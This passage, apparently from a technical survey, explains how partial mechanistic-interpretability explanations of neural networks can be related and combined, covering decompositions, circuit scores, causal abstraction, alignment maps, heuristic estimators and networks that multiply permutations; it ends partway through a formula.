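# Combining partial explanations written in different decompositions of one neural network

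## The units a network can be divided into, and why explanations are partial

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the parameters, often billions of them, and nobody writes down the resulting algorithm. A researcher who wants to know how a trained language model adds two numbers or picks a verb form has to reverse-engineer it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits that work into three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and test the description.

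The first step in explaining a network is to divide it into parts, and researchers have not agreed on how to do this. A decomposition is any way of dividing a network, or its activity, into parts that an explanation can refer to. Researchers have used neurons, attention heads, directions, learned features, and graphs built from any of these. Most of the resulting explanations cover only some of what the network does. The field therefore has a growing number of partial explanations that refer to different parts of the same networks, and it is often unclear whether two of them are compatible.

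### Activations, heads and neurons

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers, which it then updates layer by layer. Any such list, at any point in the network, is an activation vector. The main one at each token position is the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and the normalisation steps left out:

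$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

The attention term is itself a sum over several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then brings over a transformed mixture of what it finds there. Heads are how information travels between tokens. The other term, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately:

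$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector $h$, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$, the output of the nonlinearity.

The number of neurons needed to explain a behavior can depend heavily on where in the MLP they are measured. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, makes verbs agree with subjects. To account for this behavior, they needed about 100 times fewer coordinates when they took them just after the nonlinearity than when they took them from the MLP's final output. They suspect that the nonlinearity $\sigma$ is the reason. Because $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, those particular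 axes matter to the computation, and researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis. Papers also differ in what they call a neuron. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of such units by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), uses the word for any coordinate of any activation vector, so two papers that both discuss "neurons" may be discussing different objects.

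### One vector in two bases

If a layer has two neurons, with values 4 and 3 on some input, its activation vector is $x = (4, 3)$. These are the coordinates of $x$ in the neuron basis, where a basis is the set of directions used to write a vector down. Another basis consists of the directions $u = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $v = (-0.6, 0.8)$, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The coordinate of $x$ along $u$ is $0.8 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 3 = 5$, and along $v$ it is $-0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 3 = 0$, so the same vector is $(5, 0)$ in this basis. The network is unchanged, but its activation is now described by one active direction instead of two active neurons.

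A direction is thus a weighted sum of neurons. As Mueller and colleagues point out, the weights (here 0.8 and 0.6) are not stored anywhere in the network, so a researcher has to find them, usually by training something extra. Researchers can test neurons one at a time, but there are infinitely many possible directions. A subspace is a set of directions treated as one unit. If the layer had a third neuron, the plane containing $u$ and the third neuron's axis would be a subspace that includes all of the third neuron but only one mixture of the first two.

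The choice of basis starts to matter when someone intervenes, because switching off one unit is a different experiment in each basis. Setting the first neuron to zero leaves $(0, 3)$, which is $(1.8, 2.4)$ in the other basis, so the coordinate along $u$ falls and the one along $v$ rises from zero to 2.4. Setting the coordinate along $u$ to zero instead sets both neurons to zero.

Researchers moved away from neurons as units because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition.

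### Learned features

If a layer does use more directions than it has dimensions, no ordinary basis will list them all. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to find such a list. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

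Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the matching entry of $z$ gives the strength of that direction on the current input. Such a learned unit is a feature (some papers say "latent"), and the full set is a dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second, the sum of the absolute values in $z$, penalises heavy use of features. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance.

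The two-neuron layer shows what the second term does. Give it a dictionary of three directions: the two neuron axes and $u$. The vector $(4, 3)$ is then 4 of the first plus 3 of the second, at a penalty of $7\lambda$, or simply 5 of $u$, at a penalty of $5\lambda$. Both rebuild the vector perfectly, and training favours the shorter description. (This works only because decoder columns have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty for free by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the columns.)

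Real dictionaries never rebuild everything. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as dimensions on Pythia-70M, a small research language model, and wrote each activation vector as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

with $v_i$ for the feature directions, $f_i(x)$ for their strengths and $\epsilon(x)$ for whatever the SAE missed. That remainder accounted for between 1 and 15% of the variance.

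A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE and nearly the same loss, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore gives a sparse approximation of the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE redescribes a vector the MLP has already produced and leaves that computation unexplained. Barez and colleagues discuss a version spanning all layers of an 18-layer model. When its predictions replaced every MLP's output, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. Researchers can restore an exact match on a single prompt by freezing the attention patterns and adding correction terms for what the transcoder misses.

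To compare two features, researchers usually take the cosine similarity of their decoder directions,

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Between $u$ and the first neuron's axis it is 0.8. The measure helps to find duplicates within a dictionary and to match features across dictionaries, which can disagree even when they come from the same layer. It compares only what the features add to the reconstruction. Two features with nearly parallel decoder directions can still switch on for different inputs, because that depends on the encoder.

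### Circuits and their scores

An explanation has to cover how heads, neurons and features work together, as well as what each one does. We can treat the network as a graph whose nodes are the units of some decomposition and whose edges are the paths from one unit's output to another's input. A circuit is a subgraph that supposedly produces a given behaviour. In a well-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

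The basic test of a circuit is ablation, which means replacing a unit's activity with something uninformative and seeing what changes. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on a unit's average activity as a constant. They instead used the unit's mean activity over similar sentences with unrelated names, which removes information about which name appeared but keeps the information that there was a name.

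Two scores summarise such tests. Let $m$ measure the behaviour, typically as the logit difference (how far the network's raw score for the right answer exceeds its score for a wrong one). Write $m(M)$ for the whole network, $m(C)$ for the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, $m(M \setminus C)$ for the network with the circuit itself ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the network with everything ablated. Then

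$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, confusingly, 0 on completeness, because the behavior should disappear when the circuit is removed. Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 4 in the whole network, by 3 with the circuit alone, by 1 with the rest alone and by 0 with everything ablated. Faithfulness is then 0.75 and completeness is 0.25.

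The two scores need not add up to 1. If a network has two routes to the answer, each sufficient alone, a circuit containing one route has a perfect faithfulness of 1 and the worst possible completeness, also 1, because the other route still produces the answer. Wang and colleagues found a version of this in GPT-2 small, where certain backup heads copy the name only after the usual ones are ablated. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the different completeness test they used, which removes the same set of units from the circuit and from the whole network and measures how much the two outputs then differ. Completeness figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

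### What an explanation leaves out

A circuit found on one set of prompts may not hold on others, and this gap is the easiest to overlook. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four standard tasks and checked in three models whether a circuit found on one variant stayed faithful on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

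A circuit can score high on faithfulness across a broad set of inputs without being a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using an equal mix of addition and box prompts, and the circuit they found combined two mechanisms. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as that of the circuits found separately for each task. The separate addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, worse than the fully ablated network. Only 28% of the mixed circuit's edges belonged to both separate circuits, and most of the rest belonged to just one of them.

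Other explanations leave out components. Wang and colleagues based theirs on interventions on attention heads alone. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, GPT-2 small could no longer do the task, so the MLPs contribute something that the 26-head explanation does not cover.

An explanation may also cover only part of the effect. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and circuits small enough to read can capture much less of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues cut one of their verb-agreement circuits down to 86 nodes to keep the number of units they had to label manageable, and its faithfulness was 0.21. The circuit shows one route through the network clearly but doesn't account for about four fifths of the behaviour.

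Explanations in learned features also have the error term $\epsilon(x)$. Marks and colleagues kept these errors in their graphs as unlabelled nodes, and deleting the ones in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Explanations in neurons have no such error term, because the network computes neuron activations itself.

### How two explanations can be related

Two explanations may be the same claim in different words. For example, anyone who knows the conversion can derive "the direction $u$ is at 5 and $v$ at 0" from "the neurons are at 4 and 3", or the reverse, along with the predictions for every intervention. Explanations may instead be complementary, each covering inputs or components that the other omits, as an account of the MLPs in Wang and colleagues' task would complement the account of the heads. One explanation may also refine another, keeping its claims and adding detail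 to them. An account that names the neurons responsible for a step refines one that assigns the step to their whole MLP.

Partial explanations may also conflict, and the conflict can be hard to see. For example, one researcher may hold that a network's output depends only on the first neuron of the two-neuron layer, and another that it depends only on the coordinate along $u$. If the second neuron is always at three quarters of the first on ordinary inputs, both accounts predict every output correctly. If the second neuron is then set to zero, the first account predicts no change in the output, while the second predicts that the output will respond to the drop along $u$ from 5 to 3.2. At most one account is right, and only an intervention reveals the conflict. This is why causal abstraction, the formal theory of when a simple model is true of a network, relies on interventions.

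Explanations in different decompositions can also seem to conflict when they are compatible. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, explained the same six tasks in five models twice, once with heads and whole MLPs as units and once with neurons. For each prompt they took the top 10% of units and measured what share of these recurred in at least half of the task's prompts. The median was 88.6% for heads and MLPs and 3.9% for neurons. With heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit hurt the task about as much as ablating another task's circuit. With neurons, ablating the task's own circuit hurt it far more. The results for heads and MLPs suggest general-purpose components, while those for neurons suggest specialised ones. Both can be true, since two tasks can use different neurons in the same MLP.

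Some disagreements between explanations come from the search method rather than the decomposition. Li and Subramani used two standard methods to score heads and MLPs, and the resulting circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 (shared units divided by all units in either circuit). Under one of those methods, circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### Why join them

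Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to do things such as predict its behaviour on arbitrary inputs or control it. A partial explanation helps with these tasks only where it applies, and usually nobody has worked out where that is. Combining two explanations could extend their coverage, and trying to do so would also reveal conflicts between them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the choice of unit is itself a hypothesis to test. They regard neurons, features and circuits as "not mutually exclusive" and want local findings to add up to cumulative accounts of a network.

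Two partial explanations may explain no more together than either does alone. For example, two circuits that each recover 60% of a behaviour may recover the same 60%. Merging explanations written in different decompositions of one network requires a translation between the two sets of units and a rule for when each account applies, and the merged explanation has to pass tests as a whole. The question is when two explanations can be merged this way, and what failure to merge them implies about the explanations or the network.

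## When two explanations can both be true of one network

Two explanations of a network can both be true only if each is true on its own. The theory of causal abstraction is the most developed account of what makes an explanation true, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets it out for neural networks. Its basic idea is that a simple model is true of a network if matching changes to both always give the same results. The definitions cover one explanation at a time. They need extending to cover two, because two explanations can each pass their own tests and still fail when combined.

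### What makes one explanation true

A deterministic causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. A neural network is such a model. Its variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and its weights determine the mechanisms. A simple algorithm is also a causal model. In the theory, the network is the low-level model, $\mathcal{L}$, and the algorithm proposed to explain it is the high-level model, $\mathcal{H}$.

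The usual example is hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm computes $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $B_2$, whether the second does, then answers "true" if $B_1 = B_2$. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms alone. For example, if only the second pair matches, the algorithm answers "false", but setting $B_1$ to "true" changes the answer to "true".

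To compare the algorithm with a network, we need an alignment. This assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, together with a function that turns the group's values into a value of the high-level variable. The groups may not overlap, and the alignment can ignore low-level variables that have no counterpart. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a hand-built network whose first hidden layer has four neurons:

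$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

Here $\mathrm{ReLU}(n)$ is the larger of $n$ and 0. The values $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal only if $x_1 = x_2$, so $B_1$ corresponds to the group $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and is true when $h_1 = h_2$. Likewise, $B_2$ corresponds to $\{h_3, h_4\}$.

An alignment gives two translations. One, $\tau$, turns a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, $\omega$, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

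$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)$ stands for the values that all the network's variables take after the intervention. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. When the translations come from an alignment with separate groups, as here, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

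A neuron can be set to any number, including ones the network never produces, so researchers mostly use interchange interventions, which take their values from real runs. They run the network on a source input, copy the values of one group, and paste them into a run on a base input. Let the base be $(1, 0, 1, 1)$, where only the second pair matches, and the source $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, where only the first does. The hidden layer is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ on the base and $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ on the source. Pasting the source's first two hidden values into the base run gives $(0, 0, 0, 0)$, the state the network has when both pairs match, so its answer changes to "true". The algorithm gives the same answer when $B_1$ takes its value from the source.

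Few trained networks match an algorithm perfectly. The common score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of these tests on which the two outputs agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{L}_{s \to b} = \mathcal{H}_{s \to b}\big]$$

The sum runs over a set $D$ of base and source inputs, and $s \to b$ marks a run on $b$ with values pasted from $s$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, so the score compares only outputs.

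### Explanations in rotated coordinates

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that computes whether two binary inputs are both 1. Its two intermediate variables hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees, so each is a mixture of both inputs. Rotating the coordinates back gives two variables that hold one input each, and the model then fits the obvious algorithm, which stores each input separately and checks whether both are 1.

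A one-to-one change of variables like this is a bijective translation. It loses no information, and every intervention on the new variables corresponds to some operation on the old ones. An abstraction of the network in one set of variables therefore carries over to the other, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. In this precise sense, two explanations written in different variables can be the same claim.

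To intervene on a subspace, a researcher changes coordinates, swaps some of them and changes back. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are a layer's activations on the base and source inputs, the new activation is

$$h_b + R^\top (R h_s - R h_b)$$

The rows of the matrix $R$ are $k$ orthogonal unit vectors, so $Rh$ lists the coordinates of $h$ in the subspace. The formula replaces the coordinates of $h_b$ in that subspace and keeps the rest of $h_b$.

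Nobody knows the right $R$ in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and a number of dimensions $k$. Gradient descent then adjusts $R$, but not the network, until the network's outputs after these interventions match the algorithm's as closely as possible. On a network trained for hierarchical equality, DAS found the algorithm after rotating one hidden layer, whereas a search for groups of neurons had failed. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) uses DAS to test several algorithms on one network and then combines them, using different algorithms for different inputs.

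*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers a test for whether two explanations are equivalent when nobody has written down the algorithms. It defines two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The test makes variants of two networks by altering components that do not matter for the task, then checks whether the two sets of variants can be told apart by the similarity of their internal representations. A score near 1 means they cannot. On the task of choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 on average against each other, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families. The test compares networks, so it does not directly settle whether two explanations of a single network agree.

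### Testing two explanations together

Suppose explanations A and B of one network have each passed their own tests, each with its own alignment. A natural requirement for joining them is a single model that contains the variables of both and has a single alignment to the network. Removing either explanation's variables from this model should give back the other explanation.

This is a stronger requirement than each explanation passing its own tests, because the joint model also predicts what happens when someone sets A's and B's variables at the same time. There can be far more of these joint tests than single ones. In a version of hierarchical equality with three possible shapes, Geiger and colleagues count $81^2 = 6{,}561$ interventions with one source input, but $81^3 = 531{,}441$ that set each of the two intermediate variables from a different source input.

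Joint tests can fail even when the two explanations share no units, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest. If either of two heads is enough to supply the right name, blocking one alone doesn't change the answer, but blocking both removes it.

A different problem arises when the explanations use overlapping directions. In a layer with two neurons, for example, explanation A's variable might be the activation's coordinate along $a = (1, 0)$, and explanation B's its coordinate along $b = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the activation is $(4, 3)$, A's variable is 4 and B's is $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 3 = 4.8$.

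Lowering A's variable by 1 along $a$ changes the activation to $(3, 3)$ and lowers B's variable by 0.6 to 4.2, so an experiment meant to test A also changes B. Subtracting $(1, -0.75)$ instead avoids this, because that direction is at right angles to $b$. The activation becomes $(3, 3.75)$, where A's variable is 3 and B's is still 4.8.

But this intervention differs from the one used in the tests A passed. It raises the second neuron by 0.75, which the original intervention did not change, and later layers may respond to that neuron for reasons unrelated to A or B. So A has to be tested again with the new intervention.

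Setting both variables at once is harder still. Suppose we want A's variable at 0 and B's at 4.8, starting from $(4, 3)$. Setting A's variable first gives $(0, 3)$, which lowers B's to 2.4. Raising B's variable back to 4.8 along $b$ then gives $(1.44, 4.92)$, which changes A's to 1.44. In the other order, B's variable is already at 4.8, so setting it changes nothing, and setting A's to 0 then lowers B's to 2.4. The two orders give different results, which violates Geiger and colleagues' requirement that interventions on different variables give the same result in either order.

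The only activation with the desired values is $(0, 6)$. To reach it directly, we need coordinates in which A's variable and B's variable are the two axes. No rotation provides them, because the axes of a rotation are at right angles and $a$ and $b$ are not. An invertible linear map does:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.75 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

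The columns on the right are the moves that change one variable by 1 and leave the other unchanged. The first is the $(1, -0.75)$ found above. The second, $(0, 1.25)$, replaces B's original move along $(0.6, 0.8)$, so B needs new tests too. Some of the new tests may also be uninformative. For example, if the second neuron never reaches 6 on real inputs, we may learn little about how the network normally works from its behavior at $(0, 6)$.

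When the explanations use more directions than the layer has dimensions, a separating move may not exist. If a third explanation of the same layer is about the direction $(0, 1)$, a move that changes only A's variable must be at right angles to both $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$. In a plane, only the zero vector meets that condition. This could be common in real networks if superposition is. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) connects superposition to sets of interventions that do not line up between two models, and describes the goal of sparse autoencoders as finding an abstraction with a stricter structure.

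Joint tests may still come out nearly right when two directions are almost orthogonal. If their cosine similarity is 0.05, lowering one variable by 1 lowers the other by only 0.05. But many small side effects can add up, so how well this works for thousands of features at once is an empirical question.

### Alignments that fit anything

The definition of causal abstraction allows any one-to-one function as the change of coordinates. Researchers chose to restrict it to rotations or linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such restrictions, and under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task.

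Besides solving the task, the network must meet four conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as text strings are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and ordered in the right way, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The theorem holds, roughly, because the activation identifies the whole input if no two inputs share an activation. A flexible enough alignment can therefore do the computation that the explanation attributes to the network: it recovers the input, computes whatever variable the algorithm has, and outputs the result as a coordinate. When someone changes that coordinate, the alignment's inverse can map the new value to an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts.

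The experiments show that such alignments can sometimes be learned. In a small network trained on hierarchical equality, linear maps gave much lower interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the intermediate variables were harder to reach there. A non-linear map gave near-perfect IIA in every layer, so the difference no longer appeared to show where the variables are stored. The most complex map gave more than 80% IIA even when the network's weights were random.

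Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on the task of choosing the right name. The algorithm they tried to map onto the models has one intermediate variable, which represents whether the two names come in the same order in both halves of the sentence. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because it assumes a network that solves the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map fitted almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps fitted that well only at the end, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's.

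However, these alignments did not always carry over to new data. When the training and test sentences used different names, IIA on the test sentences was low. For one of the hierarchical equality algorithms, which stores the first object unchanged, even non-linear maps stayed at about 50% IIA. Further experiments suggested that the map was too small to extract the information, so a perfect alignment may exist even if no one can learn it.

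### Replies, and limits on the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and compare it to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that loose definitions of computation let almost any physical system count as running almost any program. They are willing to keep the unrestricted relation as a minimal notion of implementation, because researchers can learn from it how to control the network, but they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation.

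Their reason is that we usually want explanations to predict behaviour we have not seen. Someone who solves hierarchical equality for shapes and faces by comparing the pairs should also be able to solve it for arrows, once they can tell up from down. An algorithm will support such predictions only if the alignment uses states that play a similar role on new inputs, which a contrived alignment is unlikely to do. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025) as evidence that linear alignments can do this. In that work, variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

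This is a good reason to restrict the map, but it does not show that the map should be linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks. They knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks.

Linear maps can also pass the tests for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. The model is given an extra neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. The test is then applied to a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Swapping the value along that halfway direction between a sentence about a man and one about a woman also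 moves the activation along the verb direction. The subject's gender therefore appears to determine whether the model writes "is" or "are", although the gender neuron has no effect on the output.

A parasite feature combines one direction that separates inputs by some property with another that steers the output. If the first direction separates the inputs cleanly enough, an invertible linear map can join the two directions and pass the test perfectly, even if the model never connects them. A similar result has been proved for rotations under stricter conditions.

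The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, each consisting of a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. These were enough to make gender appear to control verb number in Pythia-1B. A less artificial case was the carried digit in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. In "27 and 64", the units add to more than 9, so the algorithm carries a 1 to the tens. In "18 and 11", the carry is 0, and substituting that value into the first sum should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find the carry variable with rotations, but the new maps produced the predicted changes with high accuracy.

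Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces. The small drop suggests that the model hardly needs the subspace to add, though this is not conclusive because other components can compensate for an ablation. The geometry also supports this interpretation. The direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that steered the output, whereas the two could line up for a genuine number-agreement feature.

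Two explanations whose directions are not at right angles cannot share a rotation, so merging them requires a more flexible kind of map. More flexible maps make it easier for a false explanation to pass the tests. One precaution is to build the joint map from the two separate explanations instead of training a new one. In the two-neuron illustration, $a$ and $b$ determine the joint map completely, so nothing is left to fit, and a pass on the joint tests is evidence for the merged explanation.

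Saying that two explanations are compatible means little unless the permitted maps are limited. Without limits, two rival algorithms that give the same outputs could each pass, and so could a larger algorithm that included the variables of both, provided the network met the theorem's conditions. Researchers should therefore choose the permitted maps before merging, and apply the same limits to both explanations. A high IIA is stronger evidence when it comes from a rotation than when it comes from an eight-layer non-linear map. Researchers should also test the merged explanation on inputs they didn't use to find either alignment. Even then, the answer may not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) reports tens of thousands of incompatible explanations for one small XOR network.

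### Combining arguments about one quantity

There is another formal approach, which does not require the explanations to fit into one model. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, proposed it in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They define a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm $G$ that takes a precisely defined quantity $Y$ and a set of arguments about it, and returns an estimate:

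$$G(Y \mid \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n)$$

For a neural network, $Y$ might be the probability of a certain output over some range of inputs. Each partial explanation could supply an argument $\pi_i$. In principle, one argument could be about neurons and another about learned features, as long as both are relevant to $Y$. The result is a single number, which may be accurate even if nobody can turn the arguments into one readable account.

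When nothing is known about how two quantities $X$ and $Z$ are related, the estimator treats them as independent and estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can always be overturned by a later one. Suppose a network gives a certain answer only when two features are both active, and each is active on 10% of inputs. The first estimate is that the network gives the answer on 1% of inputs. If a second argument then shows that both features respond to question marks and are active together on 6% of inputs, the estimate rises to 6%.

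No one had an estimator that met all the requirements the 2022 paper set out. The paper's main open problem is how to accept sound arguments without also accepting spurious ones. For example, a person who looks only for correlations that raise an estimate could make the estimate very inaccurate without stating anything false.

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) suggested also requiring that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. In the simplest version, $G(Y - G(Y \mid \pi) \mid \pi)$ should be zero. They argued for stronger versions too, but it is hard to check whether a given estimator satisfies them. They also considered requiring zero average error over a range of problems, and found obstacles to achieving this in two test cases.

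There has been some practical progress on the narrower problem of estimating how often a language model produces a very rare output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods that fit a simple probability distribution to the activations of small transformers and extrapolate from it. These methods did better than ordinary random sampling but worse than importance sampling, which looks for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for having favoured them. Importance sampling needs no explanation of how the model works.

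## Networks that multiply group elements: two rival accounts joined into one

Two research teams reverse-engineered the same kind of small network, trained to multiply elements of a group, and disagreed about how it works. A third team found that both had described its neurons correctly, and merged the two accounts into a more precise one. Mathematicians understand group multiplication completely, which makes it easier to see what a merger adds and how to test it.

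### Permutations, cosets and representations

A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120. The notation $\sigma(5) = 1$ means that the permutation $\sigma$ moves whatever is in place 5 to place 1. Doing two permutations in a row gives another permutation, and $x \star y$ means doing $y$ first and then $x$. The permutations form a group called $S_5$ under this operation, because the operation is associative, one permutation (the identity) changes nothing, and every permutation has an inverse that undoes it. Usually $x \star y$ and $y \star x$ are different.

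A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group. The 24 permutations that leave place 5 alone form a subgroup, because doing two of them in a row also leaves place 5 alone. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. If we multiply these 24 on the left by a permutation that moves 5 to 1, we get the 24 permutations with $\sigma(5) = 1$. The subgroup therefore has five left cosets, one for each place that 5 can move to. Multiplying on the right instead sorts the permutations by what ends up in place 5.

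A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying matrices matches multiplying elements: $\rho(x \star y) = \rho(x)\rho(y)$. The obvious choice for $S_5$ is the $5 \times 5$ matrices that shuffle the coordinates of a vector. These matrices leave the vector $(1,1,1,1,1)$ unchanged, so we can split it off to get a four-dimensional representation, called the standard representation. It is irreducible, meaning that it does not split any further.

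$S_5$ has seven irreducible representations, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One of the one-dimensional representations sends every permutation to 1. The other, the sign representation, sends permutations made of an even number of swaps to 1 and the rest to −1. The squares of the seven dimensions add up to 120, so the matrix entries are exactly enough functions to form a basis for lists of 120 numbers, one per permutation. Writing a list in this basis is a kind of Fourier transform.

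### Two accounts of the same neurons

The network takes two permutations, $x$ and $y$, and gives a score to each possible answer $z$:

$$f(z \mid x, y) = w_b(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_u^i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[w_l^i(x) + w_r^i(y)\big]$$

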